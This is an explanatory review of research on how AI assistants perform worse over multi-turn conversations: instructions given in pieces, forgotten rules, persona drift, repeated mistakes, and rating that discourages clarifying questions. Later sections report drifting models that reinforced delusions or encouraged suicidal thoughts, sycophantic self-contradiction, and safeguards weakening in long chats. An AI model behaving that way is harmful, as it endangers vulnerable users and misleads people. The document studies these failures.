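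Noticing a gap but not asking about it thus explains much of capable models' failure to seek clarification, but little of weak models'. On harder problems, failing to identify the missing fact matters more than either failing to notice a gap or being unwilling to ask. Su and Cardie tested only older models, so it remains uncertain how much each failure contributes when current assistants handle everyday requests.

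## How much worse do assistants do when instructions arrive over several messages?

Assistants do much worse when a user explains a task bit by bit than when the user explains it in one message. In the best-known test of this, fifteen models' scores fell by an average of 39%. In tests that include newer models, the average loss was between 12% and 33%, depending on the tasks and the scoring. Most of the 39% loss came from inconsistency, where a model would solve a problem in one conversation and fail the same problem in the next.

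The 39% figure comes from Laban and Hayashi, whose paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference.

### Cutting an instruction into pieces

Long conversations usually involve different tasks from short ones, so you can learn little about the effect of length by comparing their scores. Laban and Hayashi kept the task the same and changed only how the assistant received the instructions. They took instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each one into pieces, which they call shards.

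In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. How much profit does he make? The house is now worth $200,000 and has cost him $130,000, so the answer is $70,000. In the sharded version, the user first says that a friend called Josh has sold his home and asks how much profit he made. The user then gives the purchase price, the cost of the repairs and the rise in value in three separate messages, adding in the last that they know nothing else.

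GPT-4o made a first pass at splitting the instructions into pieces and rewording them. The first piece always states the overall aim, and the rest have to make sense in any order. The researchers dropped instructions that yielded fewer than three pieces. They also dropped an instruction if a model given all its pieces in one message scored less than 80% of its score on the original. They then reviewed the rest by hand, leaving 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks.

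GPT-4o-mini plays the user in most of the tasks. It sees the whole instruction and the conversation so far, and reveals at most one piece of the instruction per message. It picks the piece that fits best and rewords it lightly. If the assistant asks what the repairs cost, for example, the simulated user can reply with the piece that gives the cost. Nobody tells the assistant that more information is coming.

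Whenever a reply contains a full answer, the system extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and the assistant keeps its best score. With five pieces it can make five attempts, while an assistant given the complete instruction gets only one. This scoring favours the sharded version, since an assistant gets full credit for a lucky early guess or for remembering a benchmark problem from its training data.

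The simulated user sometimes reveals two pieces of the instructions at once, and the system sometimes misses an answer. The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid overall, so these errors can't explain a large drop.

### The size of the drop

Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction in each condition. That came to more than 200,000 conversations. Averaging their results over the models gives these scores out of 100:

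| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing a database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calling the right tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captioning a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

(The last two tasks have low scores throughout because their scoring is strict. Captions, for instance, earn points for matching the wording of a reference caption.)

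The 39% is the average relative drop in score from the first column to the last. The documents for the summarising task were too long for two models, which leaves 88 combinations of model and task. Scores fell in 87 of them. The exception was Cohere's Command A on captions, where the score rose from 27.7 to 27.9.

Stronger models lost about as large a share of their scores as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 38%, though Laban and Hayashi point out that weak models start with lower scores and so have less room to fall. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help either, as the two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%. Losses varied more between models on individual tasks. On tool calls, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95 to 33, while Command A fell only from 99 to 72.

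The middle column is the main control, in which the same reworded pieces appear in a single message as a bulleted list. Models kept about 95% of their original score this way, so the cutting and rewording explain little of the drop. That figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers had already discarded instructions that lost more than a fifth of their score when reassembled. But that filter could not have produced the much larger gap between the middle and last columns. The smallest models were more sensitive to rewording and kept only 86–92% of their original score.

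### Repeating the instruction

Laban and Hayashi tried two ways of reminding GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini what the user had said, on the four tasks with a right or wrong answer. In the first, the user ends the conversation with a message that says the earlier answers were wrong, restates every piece of the instructions and asks for another attempt. In the second, the user repeats all the earlier pieces in every message.

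| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, then a recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Earlier pieces repeated in every message | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss for each model. Repetition recovered 18% of it for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. An ordinary product could use repetition but not the recap, because nobody knows which message will be the last.

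In the recap test, the final message contains every piece of the instructions, just as in the second row, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. The main difference is the conversation that came before, including the assistant's own wrong answers. Laban and Hayashi suggest that users ask the assistant to consolidate everything said so far, then paste the result into a new conversation.

### Worse on average, or less consistent?

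An average can fall because a model can no longer do some tasks at all, or because it now does them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi looked at the spread of scores over the ten runs of each instruction. They defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

and averaged each over all the instructions. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does when a conversation goes well. Unreliability is how far it falls when one goes badly.

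They illustrate this with an imaginary set of ten instructions. Given complete instructions, the model always solves nine and never solves the tenth, for an average of 90%. Suppose its average falls to 60% when the instructions arrive in pieces. That could happen in at least three ways:

| Results over ten runs of each instruction | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves six every time, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
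| Solves nine in six or seven runs out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Solves three every time, five in six runs out of ten, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper gives 60 for the last figure, but its own definition yields 50. Five instructions have a gap of 100 points and the other five have none.)

In the first row the model has lost an ability, while in the second it can still do everything it could before, but not reliably. The real results looked most like the third row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. Models that had been reliable lost most of that reliability. For example, GPT-4.1's unreliability rose from 14 points to 47, close to that of far weaker models.

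Aptitude and unreliability are hard to separate on four of the six tasks, which are marked simply right or wrong. On these tasks, an instruction has an aptitude of 100 and counts as fully unreliable whether the model solves it in two runs out of ten or eight. So a model that went from ten successes to two would show no loss of aptitude, although most people would say it had become much worse at the task. The finding that models keep most of their ability means only that they still succeed occasionally.

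### What makes the drop larger or smaller

People probably seldom give an assistant a task one fact at a time, so Laban and Hayashi cut each of 31 instructions in several ways, into anything from two pieces to eight. With GPT-4o, much of the loss in reliability appeared with a single follow-up message. Unreliability was 19 points for the complete instruction and 49 for two pieces.

Laban and Hayashi conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are two. Their figures only partly support this, since GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, reaching 71 points with eight pieces. The sample also exaggerates the effect of going from one piece to two, because half of a complex instruction leaves a lot unsaid. Most instructions in the main test have three to five pieces, but this test needed unusually complex ones that could be split into eight. Laban and Hayashi expect that performance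 would decline more gradually with a mix of simpler instructions.

Another possible remedy is to make the model less random. Language models choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 points to 3 on complete instructions. When the instructions came in pieces, its unreliability fell only from 41 to 32, and GPT-4o-mini's did not fall at all. With the simulated user's temperature also at 0, both models' unreliability was still about 30. In practice, a model's replies can vary slightly even at 0, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

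Warning the model that information might arrive in pieces barely helped. Laban and Hayashi added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with coding improving by 7 points and tool calls getting worse by 6. A one-line prompt helped much more in Kamiński and colleagues' tests on single questions, perhaps because a model could score there just by declining to answer. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, it still had to combine the pieces correctly after asking for clarification.

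GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored at least as well on translating ten-sentence German documents when the text arrived two sentences at a time as when they had the whole document. Each new message added sentences to translate but didn't change how the earlier ones should be translated. In the house problem, by contrast, any answer given before the last fact is probably wrong. So spreading a task over several messages doesn't in itself lower scores. Laban and Hayashi suggest that performance drops when the assistant has to produce something new, the task has several requirements, and each new requirement can change the whole answer.

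### What went wrong in the conversations

Laban and Hayashi then searched the transcripts for patterns associated with failure. The most striking involved the timing of the first full answer, which they could study only for coding and maths because the models nearly always answered in their first reply in the other four tasks.

| When the first full answer came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
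| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when their first answer came in the last fifth of the conversation than when it came in the first, although DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when it came in the fourth. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to the guesses that an early answer has to include, which the model then keeps when the user contradicts them.

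This correlation doesn't show that waiting doubles a model's score, because models weren't assigned to answer early or late. They may answer early on the instructions they understand least, and would fail those even if they waited. Scores were also lower in coding than in maths, so if models tended to answer sooner in coding, combining the two tasks would create some of the gap even if timing had no effect.

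The probe used by Kamiński and colleagues came closer to an experiment. It made premature answers far less common but clearly improved final answers for only two of the four models, so at least in that test, answering early was more a symptom of failure than its main cause.

In coding, database queries and summaries, answers also grew longer on average with each attempt. The first attempt was about as long as an answer to the complete instruction, but by the end answers were 20–300% longer. Some of this growth is expected, because only instructions with many pieces produce many attempts, and those instructions may need longer answers. But correct programs were also 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces, and correct database queries were 14% longer. This fits the idea that models patch an old answer when they should start afresh, leaving parts of their early guesses in place.

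In the summarising task, the user supplies new documents in each message and the summary has to cite them, so the citations show which messages the models used. After two messages, citations were split almost evenly between the two. After eight, 20% went to documents from the last message, 13% to those from the first and only 8% each to those from the second and third, compared with 12.5% per message in an even split. Stronger models cited documents from the middle messages more than weaker models did.

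The last pattern is that models tended to score lower when their replies were longer. For each model and instruction, Laban and Hayashi sorted the ten runs by the length of the assistant's replies. The fifth with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. This comparison is more convincing than the one on timing because it compares runs of the same model on the same instruction. Five tasks followed the pattern, and coding had the largest gap in points, with scores of 55.3 and 42.5. For tool calls, the shortest replies did worst. Long replies may contain more assumptions that the model later confuses with what the user said. It's also possible that a model writes more when a conversation is already going badly.

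### What the simulation leaves out

Laban and Hayashi describe their test as a controlled stress test, not a measurement of how assistants behave with real users. Every conversation starts with a clear goal, adds a fact with each message and ends with all the information the assistant needs, whereas real users may misunderstand a term, lose patience or want something impossible. The tasks are all analytical, in English and text-only, so the results may not apply to creative writing or to conversations that include images.

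The researchers think these simplifications make the drop an underestimate, which is plausible but far from certain. A real user can say "wait, there's more", put three facts in one message or point out exactly what is wrong with an answer, whereas the simulated user seldom objects to anything. Researchers dispute whether this passivity causes much of the drop. In the nearest comparison with real people, GPT-4o lost 14–18% of its score on high school maths when working with Chang and colleagues' online workers. It lost 28% on maths in Laban and Hayashi's simulation. The problems were different, so this only hints that the simulation may lower scores more than real users do.

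### Do newer models still get lost?

Laban has since rerun the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks, according to *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, an early 2026 news report in The Decoder. The real improvement may be smaller, because the two figures seem to use different baselines. The original test compared pieces spread over several messages with the complete instruction. The Decoder describes the new one as comparing them with the same pieces in one message, and by that measure the original drop would have been about 36%.

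In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the original 627 instructions on five models. All five still did worse when the instructions came in pieces:

| Model | Points lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Across the five models, this is a relative loss of roughly a quarter. Comparing GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.7 points with the original 39% would overstate the improvement, because the first figure is in points and the second is a percentage, and the two tests also differ in method. Li and colleagues scored only the final answer, set the temperature to 0 and capped the length of replies. GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original test and 19 in the September test, so the method alone changed the result by more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna.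 Within the September test, the newer model's loss is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, which is a real but modest improvement.

The same team tested whether a model's earlier replies were misleading it. In finished conversations, they replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. This restored only 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the lost score, which suggests the earlier replies weren't the main problem. But the effect varied widely by task. Tool calls improved by 22 points, while coding got 13 points worse, presumably because a program written earlier is often worth building on. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures.

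They then went through 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the complete instruction, replacing one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement led to a better result. Luck probably accounts for some of these, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and repeating a replacement did not always give the same result. Still, the experiment supports Laban and Hayashi's suspicion that models sometimes cannot recover from what they have already written, and it shows that clearing the conversation history is a poor general fix.

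Losses are smaller on questions that require a chain of facts. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used 750 such questions, including who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* When that question is split over several messages, the user first asks who married someone, then adds that the husband starred in something, and finally names the programme. Ten models answering from memory scored 17% lower on average when the questions were split. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18% lower and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 7% lower, while Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better.

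More than half of that 17% appeared even when the models got all the pieces in one message, so the rewording did more harm than splitting the question over several messages. Laban and Hayashi found the opposite, and the obscure phrasing of these pieces may explain the difference. The phrasing hurt GPT-5.6 Luna less, and about three quarters of its loss came from the splitting.

Handa and Azad also gave the models search tools that looked up documents after each message. The average loss was 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, a milder version of the original pattern. With four of the seven search methods, models did better when the instructions came in pieces than when they came all at once, because each message triggered a new search and so another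 chance to find the right document.

With search tools, the models in this test asked for clarification in 41% of their replies and attempted an answer in 44%. They could do little else with an opening message as incomplete as "I'm trying to find out who married someone". Assistants seem much more likely to ask when they can't produce a plausible answer than when a guess would look reasonable, as it usually does with a program or a database query. The models in this test still lost part of their score, so asking more often doesn't guarantee that a model will combine the user's answers correctly.

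These studies show that the drop persists in models released in 2026, but they don't establish its exact size. Neither of the September tests included a Claude or Gemini model. *Found in Conversation* (2026), whose training method removes most of the drop, notes that the released version of the original test has only about 100 instructions per task, too few to measure small differences precisely.

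In all of these tests, the user adds information but never takes any back. Laban expects larger losses when people change their minds halfway through. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared single messages with conversations that ask for the same final result, but in which the user clarifies, rejects or revises a request along the way. Frontier models did worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or grow in longer ones. One common error was treating a requirement as current because it appeared earlier in the conversation, even though the user had since dropped it.

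## What else weakens as a conversation gets longer?

Even when the user has told them everything they need, assistants in long conversations can drop instructions, drift out of a role, contradict themselves and repeat their own mistakes. The newest models do far better than those of 2024 on short tests of these problems, but tests with dozens of messages still show a clear decline.

A conversation can be long because it has many messages, a lot of text, or a lot of the assistant's own earlier writing. These normally grow together, so researchers can tell which one makes the assistant perform worse only by holding the others fixed, which few experiments do.

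### MultiChallenge

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, tested models on 273 conversations of up to ten turns. The model reads the conversation and replies to the last message. Each conversation belongs to one of four categories:

- Instruction retention: a user planning a children's film festival says never to suggest films rated 15 or 18 in the UK, and later asks for historical films.
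- Inference memory: a user choosing a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, and later asks for desserts to make for her.
- Versioned editing: a user changes a schedule several times, then wants to go back to an earlier version.
- Self-coherence: the assistant has said to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. The user later says that, with the wifi working, all that's left is to choose a book. Most leading models agreed.

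Human raters judged six models, and these four had the following pass rates (%):

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 59 | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| Inference memory | 37 | 42 | 15 | 5 |
| Versioned editing | 24 | 39 | 20 | 17 |
| Self-coherence | 45 | 34 | 14 | 14 |
| Average | 41 | 37 | 20 | 13 |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of the six models failed, which made an average above 50% across the six very unlikely.

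By October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, part of the company that made the test, with 82%. Gemini 4 Argon had 79% and Muse Spark 76%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the first ones, because Scale Labs had switched to a new AI judge and revised 54 of the tasks. But GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 39% on the revised test, according to Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, so models have clearly improved.

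Progress is uneven. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, March 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 82% on inference memory, while no model had passed 57.5% on versioned editing. Self-coherence also remained difficult. Reasoning before replying doesn't reliably help. GPT-5.1 scored 63% with it and 51% without, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% with maximum reasoning and 56% without.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no visible link between a model's score on MultiChallenge and the number of turns. The conversations average only about 1,200 words, which is very short for a modern model. MultiChallenge therefore shows that models overlook things in conversations, but not that models get worse as conversations get longer.

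### Forgetting instructions

Much longer conversations do show a decline. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated users who each send 50 messages asking for help with everyday activities. In the simplest version, the first message also contains a standing instruction taken from real chat logs, such as not to use any pronouns. An AI judge checks whether each reply obeys it.

Across ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy in following a single instruction fell by an average of 26% between the first reply and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three instructions at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The 63% figure overstates the effect of length, since the first reply had to satisfy one instruction and the last had to satisfy three. Even so, models followed three instructions less well when the user gave them separately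 than when the user gave them together. Gemini, the best model, lost up to 12% with a single instruction, 25% with three at once and 40% with three added in turn.

In a separate check, the judge wrongly failed about 12% of the obedient replies. These errors would lower scores throughout a conversation, so they don't explain the decline.

In another version, the user replaced the instruction every five or ten messages. Each time, accuracy returned to about its starting level, even 40 messages in. So models can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, and the decline depends mostly on how much conversation has followed the instruction. Total length may also matter, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

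This experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text since the instruction from the effect of the model's own replies, some of which had already broken the instruction. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a spoken version of the earlier test, suggests that those replies may matter. The earlier replies in its conversations had been checked to make sure they followed the user's instructions, which gave the model good examples to copy. Scores stayed largely stable as the number of turns rose, though these conversations were also short.

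Real coding conversations fit the same pattern. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), 27% of the ignored instructions in conversations of five or more turns came in the last fifth of the conversation, compared with 16% in the first fifth. But by the last fifth, users have usually given more instructions that the model could ignore.

### Drifting from a role

Assistants can also follow their system prompts less closely as a conversation gets longer. A system prompt is text placed before the conversation, which developers often use to set the assistant's role. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and one to be joyful. At each round, they put a test question to one copy and used a short program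 to score whether its answer followed its prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its prompt within eight rounds and even began to follow the other copy's prompt.

They suspected that the model was paying less attention to its system prompt. When a language model writes a word, it gives each earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share of the weight that goes to the system prompt is π. If the model weighted all the earlier text equally, π would shrink slightly with every new word. In the part of a smaller LLaMA model that they plotted, π stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns.

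This suggests that the other speaker's messages reduce attention to the prompt more than the amount of text does. The researchers explain this mathematically for a simplified model. The model's own words stay within the narrow range of internal states set by the prompt, while new text from the other speaker widens that range.

The researchers then tried increasing the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scaling down the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. For a given drop in score on a general knowledge test, this kept the model in its role at least as well as repeating the system prompt during the conversation. This result doesn't prove that falling attention caused the drift, because extra attention to the prompt might help whatever the cause, and the researchers call the link a hypothesis. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*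 (2026) cites later work that found instructions weakening in several types of model as conversations get longer.

Models drift from their usual assistant character especially when the conversation turns to the model's own nature or the user is vulnerable, according to a summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes conversations in which drifting models reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts. Replaying the same user messages while limiting how far the model's internal activity could move from its normal assistant state reduced the harmful behaviour. The number of messages was the same, so the internal shift seems to have contributed to the harm. These were case studies in which a person or another model played the user to provoke worrying replies, so they don't show how common the problem is.

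### Repeating mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of a model's mistakes from the effect of length. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each message named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Long tasks are hard even if a model never gets worse. If it does each step correctly with probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, it would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15. Its accuracy on individual steps was also falling. (The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.)

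To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. When all of these were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller models did worse than at the start. So length alone hurt the smaller models but had little effect on the largest. When the researchers added errors to the history, the large models got worse too, and more errors made them worse still. The number of messages and the format of the answers hadn't changed, so the errors must have been responsible.

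Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning first doesn't always help, however. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong attempt at the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, did much worse than it did without the attempt, even when it correctly identified the attempt as wrong. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without the attempt.

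Models may also repeat specific mistakes from earlier in the conversation. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), over 75% of the wrong answers that seven models gave to difficult science questions matched an earlier error. If the conversation contained one of three wrong options, a wrong answer picked at random would match it a third of the time. The 75% includes matches to errors made by the user, not only the model's own.

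In real conversations, a model's earlier replies can also contaminate its later ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 continue 150 conversations from WildChat. Another model judged that 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies, or 14%, were contaminated by something from an earlier reply. For example, a user asked for code that used one method of displaying data and later asked for a different method. GPT-5.2 carried over a setting from the old code, which caused a bug.

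When Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the contamination disappeared from all 96 contaminated replies they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but it is little evidence that the new replies were any good. Unrelated text leaves nothing to carry over, and the replacement may also have removed information needed for a good answer. The earlier replies came from the original ChatGPT logs, not from GPT-5.2, so the experiment shows the effect of text in the assistant's turns, whoever wrote it.

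A similar test with instructions given in pieces also suggests that the content of earlier replies matters more than their length. Li and colleagues had replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged". In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 7 points whether they used the word once or repeated it to match the original length.

Deleting old replies would make versioned editing impossible, and an assistant that can't see what it said earlier can't stay consistent with it. Agents' actions also have effects outside the conversation. If an agent overwrites the wrong file, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't restore the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the main evidence on how models respond to their own errors came from tests where those errors had no outside effects. It also describes an experiment in which agents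 repeated a failed action most often when the researchers had deleted the failure from the agents' history.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period. OpenAI gave no failure rate and didn't say whether the cause was the number of messages, the amount of text or ChatGPT's own replies.

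Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. That is encouraging, but even a small failure rate matters in conversations about suicide.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. They also measure whether ChatGPT recognises that something the user said earlier makes an ordinary request dangerous, which is closer to remembering the nut allergy than to keeping a safeguard from weakening.

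### Could single-reply training explain these problems?

Raters see the earlier conversation, so they can mark down a reply in English if the user asked for French 30 messages earlier. Rating single replies therefore doesn't necessarily make a model stop following instructions or abandon a role. Training mostly on short conversations might, because few examples would require the model to follow an instruction over many messages. Safeguards could weaken in long conversations for the same reason.

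Li and colleagues (2024) blamed drift on a mismatch between single-round training and open-ended conversation, but they didn't test this by training a model differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models remembered instructions less well on long runs and that training them for this helped. This makes a lack of practice a more plausible cause, although training can also fix a weakness that a lack of practice didn't cause.

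Preference training is a more direct explanation for some self-contradiction. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues link self-contradiction to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them. A rater might prefer a reply that agrees with the user's latest message and not notice that it contradicts an earlier one. Their test doesn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't confirm that the training is a cause.

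The tendency to repeat mistakes probably begins with pretraining. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next word will continue whatever pattern it sees, including a pattern of errors. The reasoning models that resisted this had been through reinforcement learning, which also usually scores one answer at a time, so single-reply scoring doesn't seem to be the main cause. But *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* found that single-turn reinforcement learning made a model more likely to repeat its first answer, so the evidence is mixed. A model may also get too little practice at recovering from its own mistakes when it is trained on conversations it didn't write.

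## Why would rating one reply at a time discourage questions?

The benefit of a clarifying question appears in a later reply, which a rater who judges one reply at a time never sees. If such raters prefer a guess to a question, training on their choices will make questions rarer. The reasoning is strong, but the evidence that raters have this preference is mostly indirect.

The argument has four steps:

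1. Some requests have several plausible readings, and the assistant can't tell which one the user means.
2. A clarifying question contains no answer. Its value lies in the better reply it leads to.
3. Raters who see only the question undervalue it and prefer a reply that attempts an answer.
4. Preference training makes the replies that raters prefer more likely.

The doubtful step is the claim that raters undervalue questions. Zhang and colleagues and Herlihy and colleagues both offer it only as a conjecture.

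### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask who won the football final mean soccer, and 40% mean American football. If a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0, an assistant that always guesses soccer averages 0.6 per user. Now suppose it asks which sport they mean and then always answers correctly, but the time and annoyance of the question lower each user's score by 0.1. It then averages 0.9.

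In general, let p be the chance that the best guess is right and c the cost of the question. Guessing is worth p and asking is worth 1 − c, so asking pays when

c < 1 − p

The assistant should ask only if the penalty for asking is smaller than the chance that its best guess is wrong. Here the penalty is 0.1 and the chance is 0.4, so it should ask. If 95% of users meant soccer, the chance of a wrong guess would be only 0.05, and the assistant should answer without asking.

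This assumes that the question always settles the matter. If it does so with probability s, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its best guess, the condition becomes c < s(1 − p). In the example, at least a quarter of the questions would have to settle the matter. The agents' questions in *PersonaCUABench* would not have met that threshold.

The example also treats a wrong guess as a complete failure, but users can often just say "No, I meant the Super Bowl". Asking then beats guessing in the example only if the penalty for a correction is more than 0.25, which is two and a half times the penalty for answering a question.

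### What the rating leaves out

Single-turn preference training looks for replies with a high score

r(x, y)

where x is the conversation so far and y is the reply. What matters to the user is closer to

Q(x, y) = E[R(x, y, m₁, y₁, m₂, y₂, …)]

Here Q is the long-run value of the reply. The user's later messages are m₁, m₂ and so on, and the assistant's later replies are y₁, y₂ and so on. R rates the finished conversation, and E averages over the ways the conversation could go.

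A rater who considers only whether a reply contains the right answer would give the soccer answer 0.6 on average and the question 0, though their long-run values are 0.6 and 0.9. A more lenient rater, who followed OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT and saw some merit in asking, might give the question 0.5, but that is still lower than the soccer answer's score.

Disagreement between raters causes trouble even if they can foresee how each conversation would end. Imagine that every rater has one of the two sports in mind and compares replies by what they would eventually get:

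| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer answer | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| American football answer | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Clarifying question | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

The soccer fans slightly prefer the soccer answer to the clarifying question, while everyone else strongly prefers the question. A majority vote records only that the soccer answer won, so the label is the same as if nobody had meant American football. Zhang and colleagues warn that labels made this way can produce assistants that favor a single accepted answer.

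Keeping every vote doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters differ in ways that aren't captured in the reward model's input. They proved that the usual Bradley-Terry training then ranks replies by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called Borda count, rather than by average value. (The proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.) The soccer answer beats the question under that rule, although the question's average value is 50% higher.

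The paper's example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and harms the poorer ones a lot.

### Would raters with foresight be enough?

An assistant that picks the highest-scoring reply at every turn would produce the best conversation if each reply's score were its long-run value, averaged over everyone who might have sent the request. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this using the advantage of an action, which is its long-run value minus that of the best action available. In the example, the question has an advantage of 0 and the soccer answer has −0.3. An assistant that always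 takes the action with the highest advantage needs no further planning, because the score already accounts for the future. On this view, the problem is what the score measures, rather than choosing one reply at a time.

Knox and colleagues also argue that people may already take the future into account when they judge. Suppose two people have each lost two points on a task, but one has followed the best course and the other has made a mistake that will lose four extra points overall. Most observers would prefer the first person's choices. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that a model that assumed people judge this way predicted their choices better than one that assumed they count only the points so far. They therefore suggest treating the reward models behind assistants such as ChatGPT as estimates of long-run advantage, whereas the standard interpretation implies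 that nothing after the current reply counts.

If they are right, a rater who reads "Which sport do you mean?" may already give the assistant credit for the answer to come. But estimating that credit is harder in a chat than in a simple decision problem, because the rater has to guess what the user will say and how well the assistant will use it. If the assistant used the information correctly only half the time and otherwise failed, asking the question in the example would be worth 0.4, which is less than guessing.

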